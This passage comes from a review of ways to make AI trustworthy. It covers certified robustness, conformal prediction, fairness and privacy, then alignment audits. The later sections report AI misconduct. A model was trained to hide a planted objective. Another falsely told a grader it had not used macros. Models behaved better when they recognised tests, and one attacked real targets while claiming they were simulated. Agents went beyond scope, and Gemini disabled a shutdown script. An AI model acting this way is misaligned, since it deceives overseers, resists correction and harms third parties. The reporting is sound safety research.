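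The last of these keeps most of the field's methods under a new name, but would change who sees the results and what anyone may claim from them. The first also leaves room for explanation, because it includes systems that give people reasons by discussing evidence with experts or debating each other in front of them. A radiologist who has to verify a difficult diagnosis, for example, will want to know what it was based on.

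For agents, Afroogh and colleagues propose detailed logs that nobody can alter, and software that enforces rules while the agent runs. They argue that a post hoc explanation cannot reliably reconstruct what happened when several agents choose their own tools without a preset order. A log would show when the agent in the earlier example read the email and when it deleted the backup. This is firmer evidence than the agent's own account, but it doesn't show why the agent deleted the backup.

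They also acknowledge that verification has drawbacks. Experts bring the biases of their disciplines, certification could become a bottleneck, and powerful companies might capture the panels. People without access to a certified expert could end up worse off.

### Medicines and models

Afroogh and colleagues argue that people can safely rely on something they don't understand, and they give acetaminophen as an example. Scientists still don't fully know how the painkiller works, but doctors have used it for decades because clinical testing showed that it works. Patients rely on the drug through doctors and pharmacists they trust, and users could rely on certified AI systems in the same way.

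The comparison works best for a fixed system with one job and outcomes that can be checked. Even there, the choice of test matters. Afroogh and colleagues mention a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that doctors relied on too much because it came with explanations. The model was detecting patterns in how the hospital worked, not signs of the disease. The explanations didn't reveal this, and certifying the model on records from the same hospital might not have revealed it either. Testing it at hospitals with different routines would have been more likely to expose the problem.

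Tests can also miss rare failures, a limit they share with drug trials. If a system makes no serious error in 3,000 independent test cases, its true error rate could still be about one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 errors in a million uses. A general-purpose model has too many uses for testers to try them all. Each new version would also need new tests, and developers replace models far more often than manufacturers change a painkiller's formula.

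The comparison with drug trials fails more fundamentally for the most capable models, because some models recognize tests and may behave differently in them, whereas a tablet has the same effect inside a trial as outside it. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the 3,000 clean results aren't evidence of how it will behave in the million real uses, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

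Afroogh and colleagues' second comparison, to doctors and pilots, is closer. Society certifies them without seeing into their minds, even though candidates know when they are being examined. But coworkers also watch these professionals on the job, and those who do harm can lose their licenses. Auditing a model in real use would provide some of the same supervision, though it finds many failures only after they have done damage. A fault in a model is also present in every copy, whereas a bad doctor treats one patient at a time. To learn before release whether good test results depend on the model recognizing the test, a certifier would need evidence from inside the model, and therefore the interpretability tools that the proposal reserves for developers.

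## Guarantees other than explanation

Researchers can prove or measure some properties of an AI model without explaining how it works, much as clinical trials measured acetaminophen's effects without explaining how the drug works. Robustness, fairness and privacy, which appear on the official lists in the first section, have mathematical definitions, as do accurate uncertainty estimates. Each definition relies on assumptions that often don't hold for language models and agents.

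### Small changes to an input

An attacker can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives a different answer. Many defenses worked only until someone found a stronger attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, instead proved a limit that holds against every attack up to a certain size. Their method makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the classifier gives that answer with probability *p*, no change to the image smaller than *R* can alter the result:

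*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and *R* is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white, or shift a thousand pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels each. The method works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the leading answer keeps its majority.

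Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates it from samples. If about 690 noisy copies all get the same answer, *p* is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The proof holds for any classifier, including networks of any size, but the noise reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a smoothed classifier classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and for 49% its answer was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. For a radius of 3, which needs more noise, those figures fell to 44% and 12%.

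A certificate for text usually guarantees that an answer will stay the same if no more than a given number of words are changed. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method in which a program makes many copies of the text, blanks out random words in each, and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. If each copy keeps 5 words of a 20-word sentence, a changed word appears in only a quarter of the copies, so it can shift an answer's share of the vote by at most 25 percentage points. With two possible answers, one that wins more than 75% of the votes is safe against any one-word change. Two changed words would require a share of about 95%, and for three the method can't certify any answer. *CluCERT* tries to improve on these limits by filling the blanks with words similar to the originals and discarding copies whose meaning has changed too much.

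The number of replaced words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Changing "The reactor is now safe" to "The reactor is not safe" takes one word, while a faithful paraphrase may replace every word. A certificate with a radius of one word would require the same answer for both reactor sentences but would not cover the paraphrase. In a subtler example from Wang and colleagues, changing an airline's "thoughtful" response to a "polite" one can flip a model's classification of a review. Whether that is an error depends on whether "polite" is weaker praise. A certificate for meaning would need a reliable way to measure such differences, and a language model used for this could make the same mistakes as the model being tested.

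*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies answers against random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning. This is useful for typing errors and formatting changes, but it doesn't cover attackers, who choose their wording deliberately. The method also does not yet work for long answers. Agents that read web pages face a harder problem, because whoever writes a page can include any text of any length.

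### Sets that contain the right answer

Conformal prediction turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Suppose a developer accepts an error rate of 10% and has 99 calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used in training.

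1. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new case, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every answer the model gives a probability of at least 30%. The right answer for the new case also has a score, which brings the total to 100. If every ordering of these scores is equally likely, the new score has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the right answer. This holds even for a bad model, though its sets may be too large to be useful.

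The assumption that every ordering is equally likely, called exchangeability, holds when the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. If a developer calibrates a model on biology questions and customers then ask about tax law, the model may give right answers lower probabilities than before. The scores of those answers will then tend to fall near the top of the ordering, and the sets will miss more than 10% of them. Users cannot detect this from the sets alone. The assumption is hard to defend for general-purpose models, which constantly receive new kinds of tasks. The guarantee also holds only on average, and *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that the average can hide poor results on hard prompts.

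A language model's possible answers are too numerous to list. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid listing them by making answers less specific. If a model is unsure which farm Abraham Lincoln was born on, it can just say that he was born in Kentucky. Their program splits an answer from GPT-4 into separate claims and removes the least certain ones, using a threshold set from calibration cases. This raised the share of answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% on one test of factual writing and from 75% to 95% on math problems, while keeping most of the claims. The proof still requires exchangeability.

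### When the model or its company changes

Exchangeability can fail even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated eight small language models under one setting and ran them under another. They varied the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its most likely words, and the numerical precision of the stored weights. In one test on difficult multiple-choice questions, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched, but only 63.9% of the time on average when they didn't. Other mismatches did little harm or made the sets too cautious. A developer can restore the guarantee by calibrating separately for every setting and using the highest threshold, but this makes the sets larger and works only for the settings included in the calibration.

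Other agents can also change a model's scores. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated models that answered alone, then showed them made-up conversations in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage, the share of prediction sets containing the right answer, fell from 90% to 74%. An attacker who didn't know the right answers could also target the tenth of questions on which the models were least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so someone monitoring only overall coverage might not notice.

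Hu and Su also tested a safety rule that lets a system act alone when its set contains only one answer and otherwise makes it consult a person. They looked at questions where the pressure had changed a model's first choice from right to wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in that test, the set contained only the attacker's answer on 71% of these questions, so the rule would have let it act alone.

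### Confidence over a whole task

An agent may correctly estimate its chance of success at each step and still give a poor estimate for the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a two-step task decided by a single coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each has a 50% chance of success. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds. The estimate for each step is correct in both cases, but the chance of completing the task also depends on how the steps are related.

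In experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the task.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) builds on a safe way to combine steps, which is to add up their error rates. If ten steps each have a 1% chance of error, the chance of any error is at most 10%, however the steps depend on each other. For the agent that deleted a backup during a run of about 3,000 steps, the same 10% limit would allow an error rate of one in 30,000 per step. Conformal prediction would need at least 29,999 calibration cases to guarantee that rate without including every possible answer. Those cases would also have to be exchangeable with the agent's steps, each of which depends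 on what the agent did before.

### Fairness measures that conflict

The COMPAS rearrest score set off a dispute over what counts as fair. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The vendor replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both were right, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains with one equation:

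false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

The base rate *b* is the share of a group arrested again. Precision is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, and the miss rate is the share of people arrested again whom the system had rated low-risk. The false positive rate is the share of people not arrested again whom it had rated high-risk. Take two groups of 1,000, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both:

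| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 250 |
| Arrested again and rated high-risk | 400 | 200 |
| Not arrested again but rated high-risk | 100 | 50 |
| Not arrested again in total | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

No adjustment to the system can make the last row equal while keeping the precision and miss rates equal. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable if a high-risk rating was to be equally likely to be correct for both groups.

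Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of rearrest in each group, people who are arrested again should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who aren't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same rearrest rate. They can hold approximately only if one of those exceptions is close to true. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to algorithms, and people still have to decide which condition matters most.

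These measures depend on the recorded outcomes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, its base rate will be higher, and a score that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce that difference. The measures also compare groups, so meeting them may not help an individual. A lender could score every man at the average repayment rate for men and every woman at the average for women. A 90% score would then mean a 90% chance of repayment in both groups, but a man with a perfect record could still lose a loan because of his sex, much as the Finnish applicant did.

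The conflict applies equally to a language model that scores loan applicants, because the proofs don't depend on how a system produces its scores. But the proofs don't cover most of what language models and agents do. For example, a letter of recommendation has no false positive rate, and an agent that organizes a company's files may never make a decision about a person that anyone can later mark right or wrong.

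### Privacy in training

A language model can repeat parts of its training text word for word, including people's personal details. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. For any set of possible results, it requires that

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

and that the same holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without a certain document would have a 1% chance of revealing some fact, including the document could raise that chance to at most about 7.4%.

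The usual training method limits how much each example can change the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the combined change. Google used it to train VaultGemma, which has one billion weights and an ε of at most 2. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open-weight language model trained this way from the start when it was released in September 2025. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a Google talk from June 2026, Sinha still used VaultGemma as the main evidence that the method works at production scale.

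The privacy guarantee came with a large loss of quality. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on a trivia test, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size answered 39.8%. On a test of choosing how a scene continues, VaultGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 scored 61.0%. Google's announcement of the model, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), describes it as about as useful as non-private models from around five years earlier.

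The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a phone number that appears in fifty sequences has much weaker protection than one that appears once. Google tested about a million training passages and found no memorized text. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for the non-private Gemma 2 model with two billion weights. Both results are consistent with the guarantee, which does not ensure that text occurring often stays hidden.

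*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that this kind of training can also protect against more than it needs to. It protects the data even from someone who holds the weights, while users of most deployed models see only the outputs. For agents, however, it protects too little, because it covers the training data but not what an agent reads while working. An agent built on a perfectly private model could still copy a customer's email into a public report.

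### One property at the expense of another

Private training can make a model less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, gave GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, further training on Wikipedia articles that were new to it. They then asked it to write articles on the same topics. An automatic checker compared its claims about AI topics with the original articles:

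| Further training | Claims the article supported |
|---|---|
| Without privacy | 37.7% |
| With ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| With ε = 8 | 31.6% |
| None | 32.9% |

The difference between the first and third rows was statistically significant, but the difference between the first and second was not. Human raters also found more unsupported claims from the model with ε = 16 than from the non-private one. The private models replaced rare facts with false ones rather than leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues trace this partly to the noise, which spreads probability over more words, including wrong ones. VaultGemma was also less accurate than ordinary Gemma models. Developers could easily miss the problem, because the private versions of GPT-J often had better perplexity, the standard measure of text prediction, even though they got more facts wrong.

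Privacy may conflict with other properties too. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) uses a mathematical analysis of small networks to argue that private training harms both fairness and robustness. Training on public data first can reduce the harm, but it helps less the more the public data differ from the private data, and it can be worse than skipping that step. These results for small networks don't show how large the effects would be in a frontier model.

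### Trustworthiness benchmarks

Benchmarks measure several of these properties by giving many models the same test questions. TrustLLM, an early example, tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets, according to the review *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024). More capable models tended to score higher on trustworthiness, and proprietary models generally beat open ones. A successor, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), tests language models for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics.

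More capable models are not reliably more trustworthy. *TrustLDM* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate text by diffusion, cites a study of open models in which stronger general abilities did not necessarily bring greater trustworthiness. It also criticizes earlier benchmarks for using fixed questions, which can leak into training data and let developers manipulate rankings. Suppose a model has seen 300 of 1,000 test questions and passes all of those, but only 80% of the others. It scores 86%, although 80% is a better estimate of how it would do on new questions.

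A benchmark score gives much weaker assurance than a mathematical guarantee. A model could score well on privacy questions by refusing to repeat an address it has memorized, then reveal the address when someone words the request differently. Differential privacy limits how much the model can learn from any one record containing the address, and that limit holds however the request is worded.

A benchmark score predicts a model's conduct outside the test only if real requests resemble the test questions and the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test. A failed question still reveals a real weakness, so benchmarks are useful for finding faults and comparing versions of a model. A high score is weak evidence of how an agent will behave thousands of steps into a job, when most of its input is files, tool results and its own notes.

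## Use in the oversight of the most capable models

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or habits that its developers did not intend. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test can still score well on a benchmark, so auditors also read the model's reasoning, search its training data and examine its activations. Most of the published cases below come from Anthropic, which built both the models and many of the tools, so it matters what else confirmed each finding.

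### Searching for a planted objective

In an ordinary audit nobody knows what there is to find, so finding nothing suspicious can mean either that the model is safe or that the audit was poor. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by giving a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asking four teams to work out what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model prompts, as an ordinary customer can.

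This was the model, described in an earlier section, that added extra verses to poems. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, its training began with documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

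The exercise was easier than a real audit because the teams knew there was something to find and the training data included documents describing it. If a model learned a goal from feedback, its training data may not include such documents. Only one team was restricted to prompts, so the effect of access can't be separated from the effect of that team's skill.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same task to an AI auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original exercise. They gave it different combinations of tools in different runs, including sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders (which translate activations into paragraphs) and a search of the training data. To succeed, the auditor had to go beyond noticing the chocolate and establish that the audited model had knowledge of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

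| Training data the auditor could search | What natural language autoencoders added |
|---|---|
| None | The auditor could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved |
| Pretraining text only | Nothing, because searching for "reward model" found the invented study almost at once |
| All of it | A higher success rate |

Auditors with all the data did worse than those with only the pretraining text. The first group seemed to assume the problem came from the later stages of training, and mostly searched there.

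In a typical successful audit without access to the training data, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply and read descriptions of the model's activations across it. Some descriptions attributed the behavior to known reward-model biases. The researchers had excluded the invented documents from the autoencoder's training, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the suspect model and so retained some information from them. The descriptions may therefore have reflected this retained information about the study as well as the activations. Descriptions from either source would give an auditor a useful lead.

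Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help with any combination of tools. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

The autoencoder's success depended on where in the network the researchers applied it. They used a layer just before the midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for these biases. The output of autoencoders at a layer two thirds of the way through, the depth used for Claude Opus 4.6, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor without that earlier work might have picked the later layer and missed the root cause. The descriptions also did not help the auditor find significantly more of the individual habits.

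Anthropic researchers designed the tool, the task and the grading. They changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, then adjusted it until the automatic grader agreed with their own marks on 22 reports. The correction was reasonable, but an outside group could still usefully repeat the test with its own rule.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release, when its staff had access to the weights, the training data and every other tool. In the most convincing case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

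The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. In five conversations, each with a different language, they repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to persistently treat the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

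The faulty data exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate. The descriptions also suggested a cause that nobody had thought to ask about.

Descriptions can also provide evidence about whether a false statement was deliberate. In the rigged code tool example described earlier, Opus 4.6 reported its own correct answer as though it were the tool's. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports their account of where the answer came from but doesn't independently confirm their interpretation of the model's intentions.

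An audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying example. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying that it had not. The descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and meant the line to mislead it, though this reasoning did not appear in its written output. The script is enough to confirm that the line was false, but the evidence for the motive comes from the descriptions.

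### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic encountered it in 2025 while auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers in December 2025, recounts the case.

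In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind post, Nanda explains that Anthropic researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" with those on a prompt such as "you are talking to a real user". They then subtracted the difference from the model's activations during the alignment tests, which made the model less likely to treat them as tests. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

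The jump from zero shows that the original result was misleading, but 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. The true rate on those tests could be higher, because the change only partly removed the awareness. It could also be lower, because altering activations can disturb a model in ways unrelated to tests. Researchers can check for this by subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size. If misbehavior rises just as much, the result provides little evidence about evaluation awareness.

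A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. In one run of the blackmail test described earlier, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about a test, but descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs systematically. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, translated the activations at those tokens into text descriptions, and had another model judge whether any of the descriptions showed awareness of being tested. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

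The method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. The percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled. If a description had a 0.1% chance of being flagged wrongly, and these errors were independent, sampling 50 tokens would flag about 5% of responses by mistake.

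Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test. The researchers therefore changed things that should affect such a belief and checked whether the measure followed:

- Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations. In one rewrite, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

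These results are good evidence that the measure tracks evaluation awareness, but they don't show how much awareness a given score represents. On the blackmail test, the measure detected awareness less often than the model openly mentioned it. The model's remarks took up a small part of a long response, so the random sample mostly missed them, and even descriptions of neighboring tokens did not mention a test. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a test than for concluding that a model was unaware of being tested.

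Asking the model afterward whether the conversation was a test would take fewer resources than using a verbalizer, but the question could lead the model to connect clues it had not connected while answering, and a deceptive model could lie. A verbalizer receives only one activation, so it has less information from which to infer the answer itself.

### An incident during testing

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 by having it search a simulated network for a protected piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release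 models were off. In the most serious case the model targeted the maintainer of a real software project. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Both organizations investigated, and the institute's researchers replayed the scenario in simulation, questioned the model and studied its reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, but gave invalid grounds for this. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

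One possible explanation is that Mythos 5 sincerely but carelessly concluded that nobody was real. Another is that it would have attacked anyway and the simulation story was an excuse. AISI reports that telling the model in the replays that the target was a real, uninvolved person did not reduce the rate of attacks. This favors the second explanation, although a model that suspects it is in a simulation may not believe what it is told there.

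Internal evidence can help determine whether a model attacked a target because it believed the target was simulated, or whether that belief was only an excuse. If the belief caused the attack, the model should represent the target as simulated before it decides to act, and weakening that representation should make it hold back. If the belief was only an excuse, the representation might appear only as the model writes its justification, and weakening it should make little difference. The model's written reasoning could look the same in both cases.

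Anthropic, which has access to the model's activations, analyzed the incident independently of the institute and judged the conduct severely dishonest. Lindsey lists the inquiry among those that show a growing need for such forensic work, and notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The institute's behavioral findings do not depend on internal evidence. The activations can add evidence about whether the model was dishonest, careless or confused, which affects how a developer should try to fix it.

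Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning includes a claim that it is in a simulation. Evaluators can follow this advice without determining what the model believed. An overseer who excused every such case would be relying on the model to recognize when a situation is real, which Mythos 5 did not do.

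Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays but more often generated statements that they were being tested. They may have become safer or, like Sonnet 4.5, better at recognizing tests. Subtracting the direction for evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would help distinguish these explanations.

Investigators of another incident that month had less need for internal evidence, because an agent had written down what it was doing. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark targeted the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. One agent noted that this was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. The explanations were readable, but there were too many for people to read. Outside investigators reported that they had to "heavily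 delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents".

VandeHei and Allen also quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. He wrote in September 2026 that alignment auditing was getting very hard and that keeping up would take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

### Why two laboratories changed course

Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability had hoped to explain networks almost completely, which would let a developer check every part of a model and say with confidence that none served to deceive. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up this goal to work on whatever would most help make advanced AI safe.

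One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. At first it mainly tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year, because nobody knew what better reconstructions would make possible. The team learned more once it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, such as finding harmful prompts. Simple probes did better at that task, but the team still found autoencoders useful for suggesting unexpected hypotheses. Steering also did at least as well as autoencoders at suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5.

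The team now ties its projects to "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for goals for future ones. For example, suppressing evaluation awareness in today's models is a proxy for being able to test much more capable ones. A badly chosen proxy can mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically.

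The team also tries the simplest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems and had been told that it would shut down when it requested the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by instructions to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

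This is a sensible way to handle an apparent fault, and the result of changing the prompt is stronger evidence than the model's own account. But the method depends on a chain of thought that is readable and reflects the model's reasoning reasonably well, and recent models write down less of their reasoning.

Some readers of the DeepMind post objected that major discoveries rarely come from working toward a planned use. One asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict, before developing their theories, what practical effects they would have within ten years. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It advises those who do to stop after about two weeks and check whether they have found something that works on a measurable task. The disagreement is partly about time, because a theory that takes twenty years to develop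 will come too late to help if dangerous systems are only a few years away.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. According to Lindsey, its focus had shifted over the previous year toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now works on detecting misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words, and on tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize from training.

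Lindsey gives two reasons why it has become more urgent to inspect activations directly, even with imperfect tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Recent incidents have also created a need to explain to the public why a model misbehaved.

Anthropic already runs monitors based partly on tools that translate activations into words, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This assessment is fair because such translations often contain false details. A monitor that raises occasional false alarms can still be useful if someone checks them, but the absence of alarms is not enough to justify releasing a model.

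### How much to expect from interpretability

In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and compared this to a brain scan for AI. He argued that developers should not deploy extremely powerful systems without understanding how they work. Audits since then have made this goal more plausible, because interpretability tools have found real faults in frontier models. But at the end of 2026, Anthropic does not consider its internal monitors reliable enough to serve as its main defense.

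Nanda argued in an essay the following month that neither interpretability nor any other foreseeable method will reliably find deception in advanced models. An auditor may find evidence of deception but can't prove its absence, because it could be in a part of the network that the tools fail to explain. He still supports the research, since an imperfect method can add a layer of protection. In his later talk he describes it as useful to other areas of safety but "not a silver bullet".

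The value of an extra monitor depends on how many cases it catches that the others miss. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's reasoning misses 20 of 100 deceptive acts, and one that reads its activations misses 30. If their errors are independent, only about 6 acts will go undetected. If the second monitor misses every act that the first misses, 20 will go undetected and the second monitor adds nothing. Reading activations is most likely to help when a model has left something out of its text, because a monitor that reads only the text fails there.

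In AI Frontiers in May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubted that explaining networks by their mechanisms was worth the investment. They argued that years of work had produced little of practical use, and that a large model may be too complex to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They preferred to study and control patterns spread across a whole network without first identifying its small parts, much as meteorologists study storms without tracking every molecule.

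The Sonnet 4.5 case supports Hendrycks and Hiscott on method, since the researchers needed only a difference between activations and no account of any circuit. The DeepMind team's move away from seeking complete explanations also fits their criticism. But the language-switching case does not support dismissing all work on model internals, because reading activations led researchers to faulty data they had not known about. Natural language autoencoders don't explain mechanisms in the sense Hendrycks and Hiscott criticized, so the evidence on both sides points toward tools that read activations without explaining mechanisms.

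These disagreements would be easier to settle if anyone knew how often the tools are wrong. Osborne and Barez (2026), in the University of Oxford article *Expert Comment*, say better measurement tools are urgently needed to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. The audits support their call. Researchers can show that a score for evaluation awareness rises and falls as expected, but they can't convert it into a probability that a model knew it was being tested. With planted objectives, they can count successes, but only for problems someone was able to plant.

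### Answers that people cannot check

An audit looks for misconduct, which people can usually recognize once they see it. Overseers face a different problem when a model gives an honest answer that no expert can judge. One approach is to teach people enough of what the model knows that they can judge the answer.

Schut and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. They looked for directions in its activations that separated the line of play it chose from weaker lines it had considered. They treated these directions as candidate concepts and kept those that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves after training on positions that illustrated it, and new if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between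 people.

Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles. The sample is small, and practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that a network's activations can contain knowledge that experts lack but can learn.

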